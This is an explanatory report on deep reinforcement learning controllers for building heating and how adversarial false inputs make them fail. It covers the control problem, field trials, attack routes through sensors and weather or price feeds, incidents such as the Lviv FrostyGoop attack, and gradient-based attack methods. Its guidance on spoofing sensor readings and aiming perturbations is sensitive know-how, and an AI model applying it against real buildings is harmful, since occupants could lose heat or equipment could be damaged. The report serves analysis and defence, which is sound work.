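# How deep reinforcement learning controllers for heating and building climate fail under adversarial inputs

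## What does a learned heating controller do, and what counts as a failure?

Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) equipment keeps a building's rooms within a temperature range that its occupants accept. A controller sets how hard that equipment works, typically once every few minutes to once an hour. HVAC equipment accounts for about 15% of the greenhouse gas emissions that people cause and energy costs of roughly $1 trillion a year, according to *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026). Most buildings rely on thermostats and fixed rules. One possible improvement is reinforcement learning, in which a computer program learns by trial and error, almost always in a simulator, to increase a numerical score called the reward. It was first tried on building control in 1998, according to *An experimental evaluation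 of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues, 2024), and the field grew quickly once deep neural networks came into use.

Training produces a policy, here a neural network that turns the latest readings and forecasts (together, the observation) into an action such as "run the heat pump at half power". The policy acts on whatever numbers it receives, so the action may change if a sensor drifts or somebody alters the numbers on purpose. How much that matters depends on the problem the controller solves.

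### The control problem

In the simplest useful model, a house has a single temperature T. It loses heat to the outdoors in proportion to the temperature difference, and gains heat from its equipment, the sun and the people inside:

C · dT/dt = H · (T_out − T) + Q + G

C is the heat capacity of the house, H its heat loss per degree, Q the heat from the heat pump and G the free gains. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) gives an equation of this form as the simplest suited to control. More detailed models add separate temperatures for walls, floors and neighbouring rooms.

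The example from here on is an invented house that loses 200 W for every degree of difference between indoors and outdoors and needs 10 kWh of heat to warm by 1 °C. Dividing the second number by the first gives a time constant of 50 hours, which is how long the unheated house would take to lose about 63% of its temperature difference from the outdoors. Its heat pump delivers up to 8 kW of heat and produces three units of heat per unit of electricity. When it is 21 °C inside and 0 °C outside, with no heat from sunlight, people or appliances, the house needs 4.2 kW of heat, or 1.4 kW of electricity, to hold its temperature. The temperature falls by about 0.4 °C in the first hour if the pump is off, and rises at nearly the same rate if the pump runs at full power.

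The optimal control problem is to choose the heat output over time so as to minimise

∫ [ p(t) · P(t) + w · D(t) ] dt

where P is electric power, p its price, D the number of degrees by which the room lies outside the comfort band, and w the price put on one degree-hour of discomfort. The heat balance above and the limits of the pump constrain the choice. Weather and prices enter the problem as forecasts that the controller cannot influence.

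Because the house stores heat, a controller can save money by choosing when to run the pump. Suppose electricity costs 10 cents per kWh in the afternoon and 30 cents for three hours in the evening, and the occupants accept anything from 20 to 22 °C. A controller that holds 21 °C throughout uses 4.2 kWh at the high price. It is cheaper to warm the house to 22 °C beforehand, which takes a little under three hours at full power, and then switch the pump off. Three hours later the house is at about 20.7 °C, still within the accepted range. The warmer house loses heat slightly faster, which wastes about 0.15 kWh, but the plan still saves around 80 cents.

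### Thermostats, planners and trained policies

A thermostat reacts to the difference between the measured temperature and a setpoint, without planning ahead. In the example house, it would run the heat pump straight through the expensive evening. The rule-based benchmark in *Counter-Dyna* (Ruiz de Vargas, Raisch and colleagues, 2026), for example, switches a simulated heat pump once an hour, on if the temperature is below 21.5 °C and off if it is above. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control refines this by basing its output on the current gap between temperature and setpoint, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. Many heat pumps also follow a heating curve, a fixed table that gives the water temperature for each outdoor temperature.

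Model predictive control (MPC) computes a plan explicitly at each step, as *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes. The controller uses the current temperature, forecasts and a model of the building to find the sequence of heating actions with the lowest predicted cost over the coming hours (24 in this study). It carries out only the first action, then repeats the calculation an hour later with fresh measurements. The study's cost function added 15 cents per kWh of electricity, 80 cents per kW of peak demand, and a penalty for each degree-hour away from the target temperature. Equipment limits enter as constraints, so no plan can require more heat than the heat pump can deliver. The drawback is that somebody has to build and calibrate the model for each house.

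In principle, the best action in any situation is the one that minimises the immediate cost plus the lowest achievable later cost. MPC calculates that action afresh for each situation. Reinforcement learning instead fits one function to all situations in advance, by running the simulated building through many winters and adjusting a neural network towards actions that earned more reward in the long run. The trained network then makes each decision in a single pass, with no optimisation and no explicit building model. It approximates the best action on average over the situations that came up in training, but the procedure does not guarantee a good action for any particular input.

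It is unsettled how close such policies come to the optimum, and all the evidence is from simulation. Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues cite earlier work by Fu and colleagues in which both MPC and reinforcement learning reached more than 90% of a theoretical optimum that combined energy cost, comfort and smooth operation. Huang, Assmuth and colleagues found a larger gap in a 2026 study of heat pumps under changing electricity prices. Their discussion puts the best policy's heating cost about 29% above that of MPC, but their results table puts it 43% above, and the three training runs varied too much for either figure to be precise. Their MPC also had an exact model of the simulated house, which no real installation has. The difference in behaviour is easier to trust. MPC lowered costs by letting the temperature stay near the edges of the comfort band, while the policy kept it nearer the middle.

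*Evaluation of reinforcement learning and model predictive control for apartment heating* (Tarvainen, Hirvijoki and Laukkanen, 2026) compares the two methods in a simulated apartment building with a hot-water store. Model predictive control (MPC) cost less than reinforcement learning when the store held one or three days of winter heat. The two cost about the same when it held a week's worth, probably because the MPC planned only 24 hours ahead. Simple rules can also be hard to beat. In a simulated five-zone office, Manjavacas and colleagues found that no learned controller earned more reward than fixed seasonal setpoints in any of three climates. In a simulated data centre, one of their algorithms earned more reward than the rules in all three climates, but temperatures were outside the limits more of the time.

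Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues treat these methods as layers that can be combined on the same plant. A learned policy can tune a PID loop, replace it, work with MPC, or send setpoints to an ordinary thermostat. In the last arrangement, the thermostat still provides some basic automatic control if the policy goes wrong, but it will also follow a bad setpoint.

### What the training rewards

The reward is the control problem's cost with the sign reversed. Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues use a typical one for their simulated house:

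r = −(w_D · D + w_C · K)

D is the discomfort during the time step, measured in Kelvin-hours. One Kelvin-hour is 1 °C outside the comfort band for an hour, or half a degree for two hours. K is the electricity cost in euros per square metre of floor. The weights are w_D = 1 and w_C = 100, so one Kelvin-hour counts as much as one cent per square metre, or €1.50 in a house of 150 m². Keeping the example house one degree cooler for an hour saves only about 2 cents at the evening price above, so a policy that lets the rooms stay cold scores badly.

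Other papers weight comfort differently against energy use or price. Huang and colleagues multiply their discomfort term by 1,000 and their price term by 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) divides the energy term by a quantity that grows with discomfort, so power use counts for less when rooms are too cold or too hot. All these formulas penalize temperatures outside the comfort band, but the controller can still allow them.

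The controller in Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues' study receives an observation of 19 numbers. Four encode the hour and the weekday, seven give the outdoor temperature now and over the next six hours, and seven give the electricity price for the same times. The remaining number is the room temperature, the only one that comes from a sensor inside the house.

Three training algorithms are common in this literature. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the long-run reward of every available action and takes the one with the highest estimate, so it needs a finite set of actions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) directly adjusts the policy to favour actions that turned out better than expected, and clips each update to limit how much the policy changes at once. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains one network to choose actions and another to score them, and adds a reward for varied choices. It also reuses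 old experience, which usually lets it learn from less data than PPO.

A controller's actions can be discrete or continuous. Huang and colleagues gave their DQN five power levels, from off to full in steps of a quarter, and let one version of PPO choose any level in that range. Discrete actions multiply quickly when the controller sets several things at once. Four fan speeds, four damper positions and three water temperatures make 48 combinations. However, Tarvainen and colleagues got better results from an on/off choice than from a continuous one. A slightly wrong reading either leaves an on/off policy's action unchanged or, in the example house, makes it switch 8 kW of heat, while a continuous policy's output can shift by any amount.

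### Learned controllers in real buildings

Few of these controllers have run in real buildings. *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control* (Guo, Ham and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 survey in which only about 11% of studies had applied reinforcement learning in a real building. Six years after that survey, Manjavacas and colleagues still call commercial controllers based on deep reinforcement learning "virtually non-existent" compared with PI loops, heating curves and rules.

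Mulayim and colleagues made the best comparison of MPC and reinforcement learning in a home, running each for a month in an occupied 1920s house in West Lafayette, Indiana. Earlier peer-reviewed tests of reinforcement learning in homes totaled 43 days across four studies, and 30 of those days were in one Swiss demonstration building. The Indiana house has 208 m² of floor, an air-to-air heat pump, and electric resistance heating as an expensive backup. Neither controller could command the heat pump directly, so each calculated the best power level, predicted the resulting temperature, and sent that temperature to the thermostat as a setpoint.

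The MPC data come from February and March 2023 and the reinforcement learning data from January and February 2025, so Mulayim and colleagues fitted curves of daily energy use against outdoor temperature and compared them between −7 and 5 °C. They discarded days with less than 20 hours of operation, which left 23 days each for MPC and reinforcement learning and 65 for the existing controller. Reinforcement learning used 22% less energy than the existing controller, and MPC used 20% less. The 95% interval for reinforcement learning was 14 to 30%, so the two-point difference is weak evidence that it saves more energy than MPC.

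Part of the saving came from cooler rooms. On a cold day, the learned controller held 19 °C when the occupants had asked for 20 °C. Adjusting for the actual indoor temperature reduced the saving over the existing controller to 7.3% for reinforcement learning and 12.7% for MPC, and the interval for reinforcement learning then included zero. A standard estimate of the share of people who would feel uncomfortable averaged 7.6% under the existing controller, 9.3% under MPC and 14% under reinforcement learning, or 10% using the thermostat's own sensor. The occupants filed three complaints during the learned controller's month. Some of this difference in comfort reflects a design choice rather than the method itself, because MPC retuned its discomfort penalty every 12 hours to keep the estimate below 10%, while reinforcement learning used a fixed penalty of $3 per degree-hour.

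Reinforcement learning took less labour to set up. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that a new house needs two engineer-days for the learned controller and five for MPC, plus about four for sensors in either case. They also estimate that one engineer-day can cost more than $1,000, which is several years of savings for a typical home. But the learned controller was more fragile in operation. Failures of outside data services and measurements interrupted it five times, for about seven days in total. It updated itself every midnight from the day's data, so a command that never reached the thermostat could also corrupt what it learned. At one point, its model of the house incorrectly represented sunshine as cooling the rooms.

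The Indiana policy was an MPC calculation with nine adjustable parameters, not a large neural network. It first imitated the old controller and then tuned itself. The trial shows that reinforcement learning can run a real heat pump, but it is weak evidence about deep networks, including how they respond to adversarial inputs.

For their Madrid trial, Manjavacas and colleagues trained a deep network entirely in simulation, then let it run the heat pump and underfloor heating of an occupied three-storey house from 24 March to 5 April 2026. Every half hour it set the water temperature and the valves of all heating circuits. Temperatures mostly stayed within the limits. Where rooms got too warm, the sun was the cause and the valves were already closed. The researchers did not compare the network with another controller in the field, and the weather was mild, so the trial cannot show how much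 energy it saved.

It is more informative about inputs. Two sensor readings that the simulator had supplied did not exist in the real house, so the team had to retrain the controller. Indoor humidity also behaved differently than in the simulator, because people showered and left the bathroom door open. This mattered because an analysis of the trained network ranked humidity with indoor temperature and time of day among the strongest influences on its actions.

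A second field result published in 2026 comes from MPC, although it is often called AI control. In *AI-Based Predictive Controller for Residential Heat Pumps*, Frison, Gölzhäuser and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to forecast indoor temperature and an optimiser to choose the water temperature. In a renovated house with radiators, daily electricity use fell by 8 to 11% over the 2024/25 heating season.

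For commercial cooling, Guo and colleagues tested a DQN for nine days in 2023 in a 60 m² office cell at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, with heated mannequins in place of staff. During working hours, the policy chose among four combinations of outdoor-air damper position (nearly shut or fully open) and chilled-water temperature (6.7 or 10 °C). On mild days it opened the damper, used outdoor air for much of the cooling, and saved 16.8% compared with a rule-based controller. On a hot day it kept the water at 10 °C while the room overheated, until a separate safety rule overrode it after an hour. Guo and colleagues could not establish why, but they suspect that training included too few hot conditions.

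Reported savings from commercial buildings are somewhat suspect. Khabbazi and Kircher considered 80 papers on field tests of advanced control. Only 34 described tests that controlled a whole building, and none of the other 46 explicitly accounted for heat flowing in from neighbouring rooms. In a simulated example, they controlled a quarter of a building and found an apparent saving of $1.83 over five days, but energy for the rest of the building cost $1.21 more as a result.

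### Three kinds of failure

The Berkeley policy failed on a hot day without an attacker. An attacker tries to cause such failures at will by altering the policy's observations.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the observation, chosen to make the controller perform as badly as possible. If o is the true observation, the policy receives o + δ instead. The perturbation budget ε caps the size of every component of δ, usually as a fraction of that input's normal range. With a budget of 5%, an indoor sensor that normally reads between 15 and 25 °C can be off by up to 0.5 °C, an outdoor temperature between −10 and 30 °C by up to 2 °C, and a price between 0 and 40 cents by up to 2 cents. The attacker may know the network's internal parameters (a white-box attack) or may not (a black-box attack).

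Adversarial regret measures the damage:

regret = J(policy with altered observations) − J(same policy with true observations)

J is a quantity to be minimized, such as electricity use or money spent, and both runs share the same weather, prices and starting temperature. Regret compares the policy with its own undisturbed performance rather than with the optimum, so a controller that performs poorly even when undisturbed can have a small regret.

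The mildest failure is a changed action. Suppose an indoor reading 0.3 °C too high makes an on/off policy stop the pump in the example house for one 15-minute step. The house cools by only 0.1 °C, and the next correct reading restarts the pump. The number of changed actions is therefore a measure of how sensitive the network is, but it indicates very little about harm.

Errors raise the cost of heating only if they persist or occur when electricity is expensive. If false readings keep the example house at 22 °C instead of 21 °C, it loses an extra 0.2 kW of heat. Electricity use rises by about 1.6 kWh a day, just under 5%, but the occupants may not complain because the temperature stays within the comfort band.

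The reward trades comfort violations, which researchers often count in degree-hours, against money, but no saving should justify breaking a safety limit, such as by letting a room reach a temperature that endangers a frail occupant or restarting a compressor often enough to damage it. Manjavacas and colleagues limited their Madrid policy to two decisions an hour, partly to protect the compressor. An attack can also lower costs while making the building less safe. If it makes the policy leave the pump off in January, the electricity bill falls, so a study that measured regret only in kilowatt-hours would record an improvement.

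## How could false readings reach a building controller?

An attacker can exploit a policy only by changing one of its inputs, and some inputs are harder to change than others. Anyone in a house can reach the wall thermostat, but the weather forecast comes from an outside company.

| Input | Usual source | Who could alter it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Room temperature | Thermostat or wall sensor | Occupants, maintenance staff, anyone who can write to the building's network |
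| Outdoor temperature | Sensor on an outside wall, or a weather service | Anyone who can reach the sensor, or the service |
| Occupancy | Motion or CO2 sensors, booking calendars | Occupants, staff who edit the calendar, anyone who can write to the network |
| Energy use | Electricity and heat meters | The utility, the metering company, anyone with access to the meter's data link |
| Weather forecast | Online service | The service, or an intruder in its systems or in the link to the building |
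| Electricity price | Supplier or market operator | The same, for the price feed |

Some of these changes require no computer at all. A lamp next to a thermostat raises its reading, and so does afternoon sun.

Readings are often too easy to change over the network. Some building management systems, which link heating, ventilation, lighting and fire safety equipment, still use older communication standards such as BACnet and Modbus. These have neither encryption nor authentication, according to Help Net Security's *Your smart building isn't so smart without security* (2025), so a device that receives a temperature over such a link cannot check who sent it. The security company Claroty found that 75% of organisations have building management devices with flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

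### Errors that need no attacker

Sensors also fail on their own. A sensor may drift slowly away from the true value, read too high or too low by a constant amount (a bias), get stuck at one number, or stop reporting. If a sensor stops reporting and the controller keeps using the last value it received, the effect is the same as a stuck sensor. Missing data repeatedly interrupted the learned controller in the Indiana house.

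The best statistics on how common such faults are come from commercial buildings. *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used reports from fault-detection software on 3,660 air handlers, which condition air centrally, and 53,865 terminal units, which adjust the air for individual rooms or zones. The reports covered at least a year for 90% of the buildings. The software reported a faulty room temperature sensor on 46% of terminal units at some point. On any given day, 30% of terminal units and 40% of air handlers had at least one fault, though these figures include bad valves, dampers and control settings as well as bad readings.

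Faults involving room humidity and CO2 sensors affected fewer units but lasted longer. In the affected units, the software reported them on more than half of all days. This is a problem for a policy that relies heavily on humidity, like the one in Madrid.

These figures are somewhat uncertain. Fault-detection software raises false alarms and misses real faults, and owners who pay for it may maintain their buildings better than most. Crowe and colleagues visited some of the buildings and tentatively concluded that the software's results were generally accurate. The larger limitation for this report is that they did not measure the size of the sensor errors, so it is impossible to say how many of these faults would stay within the 0.5 °C that a 5% perturbation budget allows.

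It is also hard to isolate how much energy sensor faults alone waste. Earlier research cited by Crowe and colleagues found a median saving of 9% of whole-building energy where owners used fault-detection software, but that figure covers every kind of fault. Simulations can test sensor faults separately. *Assessment of HVAC system operational fault impacts and multiple faults interactions* (Zhong, Calautit and Wu, 2022) simulated a London office with one faulty sensor at a time, each for a whole year. When the sensor measuring the temperature of the cooled supply air read 2 °C too high, gas use for heating rose by 71%, because in winter the system chilled air that it then had to heat. A thermostat that read 2 °C too high cut gas use by 7% but made the office less comfortable.

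A 2 °C error is four times that limit, so an ordinary fault can be much larger than the perturbations researchers usually assume an attacker makes. However, a fault stays on whichever sensor happens to fail, while an attacker can choose which input to change, in which direction and at what hour.

### Reading, writing and copying

How well an attacker can aim depends on three kinds of access, which do not have to come together.

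An attacker who can read the data sees the sensor values and perhaps the controller's commands. Reading them changes nothing in the building, but it reveals when people are at home and how the controller responds to different conditions. With enough recorded observations and the controller's responses to them, the attacker could train a second network to imitate the policy and use it to look for the policy's weak points.

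An attack requires write access to some of the controller's inputs. An attacker who can write to one sensor but knows nothing about the policy can still add a constant error to that sensor's readings, much as a fault would.

An attacker who has a copy of the controller's network can mount a white-box attack, calculating away from the building which small change to the observation would shift the action most. A black-box attacker has to estimate this from recorded behaviour, trial inputs or an imitation of the network. If a manufacturer installs the same network in thousands of heat pumps, a buyer who extracts it from one unit has the network used in all of them. To attack a particular house, the buyer would still need a way to change that house's inputs.

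Write access to a sensor does not necessarily give an attacker control of the equipment. A wireless room sensor might report through its manufacturer's online service, while the heat pump takes commands from a separate controller that enforces its own limits on temperature and compressor starts. Even the legitimate controllers in the Indiana trial could only send setpoints to a thermostat.

### A simulated attack on one sensor

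Bhattacharya, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) modelled an attacker who works towards this kind of limited access in *Automated Adversary Emulation for Cyber-Physical Systems via Reinforcement Learning*. Adversary emulation means acting out a whole attack to test a system's defences. It normally takes a team of experts, and the researchers wanted to automate it.

The attack simulation represents the building's devices as a graph. Each node is something the attacker might control, and each link is an attempt to get from one node to the next, with an assumed chance of success between 50% and 90%. The last node is a single room temperature sensor. An attacker who reaches it can raise or lower the reading by up to 2 °C at each time step until the simulation ends at step 48. An alteration takes effect about half the time at first, but only one time in ten by the end.

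The controller follows a simple rule and does not learn. It blows in air at 30 °C if the reading is below 23 °C, blows in air at 15 °C if the reading is above 25 °C, and otherwise leaves the airflow off. The attacker earns one point for every degree the true temperature is outside that band, and loses half the square of the change made to the reading. The penalty is half a point for a 1 °C change and two points for a 2 °C change, which discourages large changes.

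Suppose the room is at 25.8 °C and it is 28 °C outside. If the controller receives the true reading, the study's equations give a room temperature of about 25.2 °C at the next step. If the attacker subtracts 1 °C, the controller receives 24.8 °C and does nothing, and the room warms to 26.0 °C. The attacks that the researchers' algorithms found worked in much the same way, holding the reading near the edge of the comfort band while the room stayed outside it.

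Knowing the building's physics helped the attacker only slightly. An attacker with the equations for the room temperature reached the sensor in 8.4 steps on average, compared with 8.7 for one that learned by trial and error without them. A greedy attacker, which always chose the largest immediate gain, took 10.7. When the attackers could choose among 37 sizes of alteration, the one with the equations scored 8.09 on average, the one that learned by trial and error 7.96, and the greedy one 6.39.

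This result is weaker evidence for the power of black-box attacks than it appears. The attacker without the equations practised on 50,000 simulated episodes. Nobody could run that many in a real building unnoticed, so a real attacker would need a good simulator. The controller was also a threshold rule, so the comparison cannot show how much having a copy of a neural network controller would help an attacker.

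### Why not just switch the heating off?

An intruder with deep access doesn't need subtle false readings, because they could simply turn off the heating. Most of the recorded attacks support this objection.

In 2021, attackers locked a German engineering firm out of three-quarters of the automation devices in an office building, according to Dark Reading's *Lights Out*. The firm had to control the lights from the circuit breakers. The attackers had wiped the devices, and nothing suggests that they tampered with sensor values.

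The attacks on Polish heating plants on 29 December 2025 were also plain sabotage. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, reports in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) that security software blocked an attempt to wipe the data of a combined heat and power plant with almost half a million heat customers. Its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) adds an attack on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system, but the operators recovered quickly. Neither attack interrupted the heat supply.

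The largest recent wave of attacks hit commercial refrigeration, which uses compressors and temperature controllers similar to those in building heating. KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026) traces the wave from an Israeli food plant in May to French supermarkets in October and shops in at least six other European countries in November. The attack on the Israeli plant broke compressors and stopped operations for over a week. *UK finds fix for fridge and freezer vulnerability after European hacks* (2026) reports that the French attack affected 700 commercial sites and caused 15 fires after the hackers raised temperatures. French agencies blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Freezers also failed at US military stores in August, but hacking is only suspected in that case.

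KJZZ reports that attackers with access to AI are taking control of ageing infrastructure, from water pumps to cooling systems.

### The Lviv attack

The clearest case of false measurements cutting off heat is the attack on a district heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, which began late on 22 January 2024. In the original report for the security company Dragos, *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*, Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024) concluded that the attackers had used FrostyGoop, a malicious program that reads and changes values in industrial controllers over Modbus.

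The attackers made the heating controllers report inaccurate measurements rather than trying to destroy them. The system then operated incorrectly, and customers lost heat. According to a 2025 summary from Dragos, the heat actuators failed to switch on because of false temperature readings. MITRE's *FrostyGoop Incident*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, attributes the incorrect measurements to changed parameters in the controllers, so the sensors may have been working normally. The company could also no longer monitor the controllers.

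Graham and colleagues state that the attack affected more than 600 apartment buildings and took almost two days to fix, in sub-zero temperatures. But Ukraine's security service told The Record that more than 600 households had lost heating and hot water, far fewer than 600 apartment buildings would contain, and that the company had restored both quickly. The 2025 Dragos summary gives about 100,000 customers, but this may be the population of the affected district, which The Record also puts at around 100,000.

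The Lviv attack did not involve a learned controller. The published accounts do not give the size of the false values, so the attack is good evidence that false measurements can stop a heating system, but not that slightly false ones can. It also does not fully answer the objection, because the attackers could write directly to the controllers and might have been able to stop the heating some other way.

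### When false readings are worth the trouble

The first advantage of a false reading to an attacker is that it is hard to notice. People soon complain if the heating is switched off, but a system acting on a false temperature can look normal on the operator's screen. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems* reports that US agencies raised a similar concern about refrigeration in November 2026. They warned that attackers could keep operators from seeing current temperatures and force equipment into continuous heating and defrosting.

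Staff can mistake even a conspicuous attack for a fault. According to Help Net Security's *Previously unseen entry vector used to breach Polish energy plant* (2026), staff at the smaller Polish plant assumed that a contractor had made a mistake, because maintenance work was under way on the day of the attack. They reported it only for information, and CERT Polska investigated because it knew of similar events elsewhere. In ordinary buildings, malfunctions usually go to the maintenance team and nobody records them as possible attacks. A 1 °C error in a room sensor would attract much less attention than a stopped turbine, especially where fault-detection software already reports faulty sensors every month.

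False readings also matter because they may be an attacker's only way to influence the equipment. A tenant who can tamper with one sensor, or an intruder in a sensor manufacturer's online service, may be unable to command the heat pump directly but could still affect it through the policy's response to a false reading.

An attacker can falsify outside forecasts without entering the building's systems. In the controller that Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues trained, 14 of the 19 inputs are outdoor temperatures and electricity prices. If all of these came from online services, someone who could alter the two feeds would control all 14. The same false forecast could also reach every other building that subscribes to the service. This route is plausible, but none of the attacks described here used a weather or price feed.

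## Why can a small change of input overturn a neural network's decision?

Neural networks, whether they classify images or control heating, compute their output from all of their inputs together, so the effects of small changes to many inputs can add up. Someone who can slightly alter many of a controller's inputs, for example through a false weather forecast, may therefore change its action more than someone who can alter one sensor. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that this accumulation is the main reason tiny changes fool image classifiers.

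### Many small shifts add up

Close to any one observation, a network usually behaves almost like a weighted sum. If input i rises by a small amount dᵢ, the action changes by wᵢ · dᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of that input. The total change is

w₁·d₁ + w₂·d₂ + … + wₙ·dₙ

Suppose the perturbation budget ε limits every d. The attacker raises the action most by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight. All the terms then have the same sign, so

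largest shift = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose a battery controller has 31 inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and its action runs from −1 (discharge at full power) to 1 (charge at full power). Every weight has a size of 0.2, and the attack budget allows each input to change by up to 0.03. Changing one input moves the action by at most 0.006. Changing all 31 so that their effects add up moves it by as much as 31 × 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.186, about 9% of the full scale. An attacker who can change only some of the inputs can move the action by at most 0.006 for each one.

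Random errors mostly cancel each other out. If each error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.03 and 0.03, its standard deviation is 0.03/√3, or about 0.017. The action then typically shifts by 0.2 × 0.017 × √31, or about 0.019, which is a tenth of the worst case.

A real network's weights are unequal and change from one observation to the next, but the ratio is still close to a measured one. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) attacked learned controllers of a simulated home battery, also with 31 inputs. Random noise needed almost 10 times the budget of a deliberate attack to change as many actions. The agreement is probably partly luck, because that controller chose among 20 separate actions and the attack used an imitation of its network.

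If the weights are equal, the worst shift is √(3n) times the typical random one, where n is the number of inputs. This ratio is about 10 for 31 inputs and 290 for the 28,224 inputs of an early game-playing network, which may help explain why the first attacks on learned policies needed such small perturbations.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, ran those attacks on four Atari video games. Each policy received the last four screen images, each 84 × 84 pixels. Changing every pixel by at most 0.001 of its brightness range often cut the score by half or more, although storing the image in the usual 8-bit format erases a change that small. Attacks computed on one policy also worked on others trained for the same game, though less well. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) maps the actions that a game-playing network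 chose for screens similar to a given one, and shows that small changes to the screen could switch the actions drastically. These attacks alter the policy's observations, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also list attacks on the environment, rewards, actions and the policy itself.

Broda-Milian and colleagues mostly used budgets of 0.03 to 0.05 against their battery controllers, 30 to 50 times the budget in the Atari example. A building controller has only a few dozen inputs, so an attacker has far fewer small shifts to add up than with an image.

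### How an attacker finds the harmful direction

An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate its gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each input rises. Training uses the same calculation, but for the network's parameters instead of its inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every input by the full budget, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, this produces the largest change in the output that the budget allows.

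Real networks are not linear across the whole range of allowed input changes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions, meaning parts of the input space where the network is exactly a weighted sum. The path towards the adversarial image also crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. This is strong evidence against the claim that linearity alone causes adversarial examples. The weighted sum explains how small shifts combine over short distances, but the weights can change between the original image and the adversarial one.

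Projected gradient descent handles this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. In the notation used here, the update in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) is

next input = clip( current input + η · sign(gradient of J) )

J is the quantity the attacker tries to increase, η is the step size, and "clip" returns any input that has moved more than ε from its true value to the edge of the budget. In one set of attacks, Broda-Milian and colleagues used a budget of 0.05 and 100 steps, starting with a step size of 0.01 and halving it every 25 steps. An input can reach the edge in five steps, and the remaining steps allow it to turn back if its gradient changes sign as the other inputs change. In *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) stopped their attacks on simulated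 robots at 25 steps because further steps did no significant extra damage.

The attacker also has to choose J. To make a charging battery discharge, J can be the action with its sign reversed, so that every step lowers the action. An attacker who only wants a different action might use the squared distance from the original action, but its gradient is zero at the starting point, so the search has to begin from a slightly altered observation.

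### When is the network at fault?

A heating controller should respond to temperature, so even a perfect controller will respond to a falsified reading. A large shift in the controller's action therefore does not prove that the network is faulty. Comparing the network's response with that of the optimal law, which gives the best action for every observation, helps show whether it is.

Let f be the network and g the optimal law, and write o for the true observation and o′ for the altered one. Suppose that, everywhere in the region the attacker can reach, the network's action is within δ of the optimal one. (Here δ stands for the network's error, not for the attacker's change.) Suppose also that g has a slope of at most L, so that changing every input by up to ε changes the optimal action by at most Lε. The change in the network's action splits into three parts:

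f(o′) − f(o) = [f(o′) − g(o′)] + [g(o′) − g(o)] + [g(o) − f(o)]

The outer two parts are network errors, each at most δ in size, and the middle part is at most Lε. The action can therefore change by at most

Lε + 2δ

Suppose a heat pump's output runs from 0 (off) to 1 (full power), and the optimal output depends only on room temperature, falling steadily from 1 to 0 as the room warms from 20 to 22 °C. On a sensor scale from 15 to 25 °C, those two degrees are a fifth of the range, so L is 5. A budget of 0.03 allows an error of 0.3 °C, which changes the optimal output by up to 0.15. If the network is always within 0.05 of the optimum, its output can change by at most 0.25. An attack that changed it by 0.6 would mean the network is wrong by at least 0.225 for at least one of the two observations.

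That conclusion depends on the optimal law having a limited slope, and some optimal laws jump. Suppose a battery can charge or discharge at 5 kW without losses, and a stored kilowatt-hour will be worth 20 cents this evening. The best plan is to charge at full power when electricity costs 19 cents and to discharge at full power when it costs 21. No finite L bounds the slope at that jump. A perfect copy of the optimal law would switch from charging to discharging if an attacker raised the reported price from 19 to 21 cents, a change equal to 5% of a range from 0 to 40 cents.

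Such a reversal costs the owner little on its own, because charging and discharging are almost equally good near the threshold. At a true price of 19 cents, an hour of charging gains 5 cents and an hour of discharging loses 5, so the attack costs 10 cents. Wrongly discharging the battery for an hour at a true price of 5 cents would cost $1.50.

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that, for policies with a finite set of actions, a perturbation of at most ε can change the optimal action only if the true state is within ε of a point where two actions tie or where the long-run value of an action jumps. They consider such states rare enough to ignore in complex tasks. This is doubtful for a battery that trades on hourly prices, because the price may pass close to the threshold several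 times a day and an attacker can wait until it does. But on a tariff with only two prices, 10 and 30 cents, a 2-cent error would never cross a threshold at 20 cents.

A researcher can tell a network error from a jump in the optimal control law by solving the control problem twice, both times using an optimiser with the simulator's own model. One run uses the true observation, and the other treats the false observation as true. If the optimal action changes about as much as the network's action, the optimal law is steep or jumps between the two observations. If the optimal action hardly changes but the network's does, the network is wrong.

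It helps to compare the costs of the network's action and the optimal one, as well as the actions themselves. Near a tie, the two actions may be far apart but cost almost the same, in which case the network has made no serious error. More training may reduce the network's errors, but it cannot remove a jump in the control law that the network approximates. This comparison is less reliable in a real house because the optimiser's model is only approximate.

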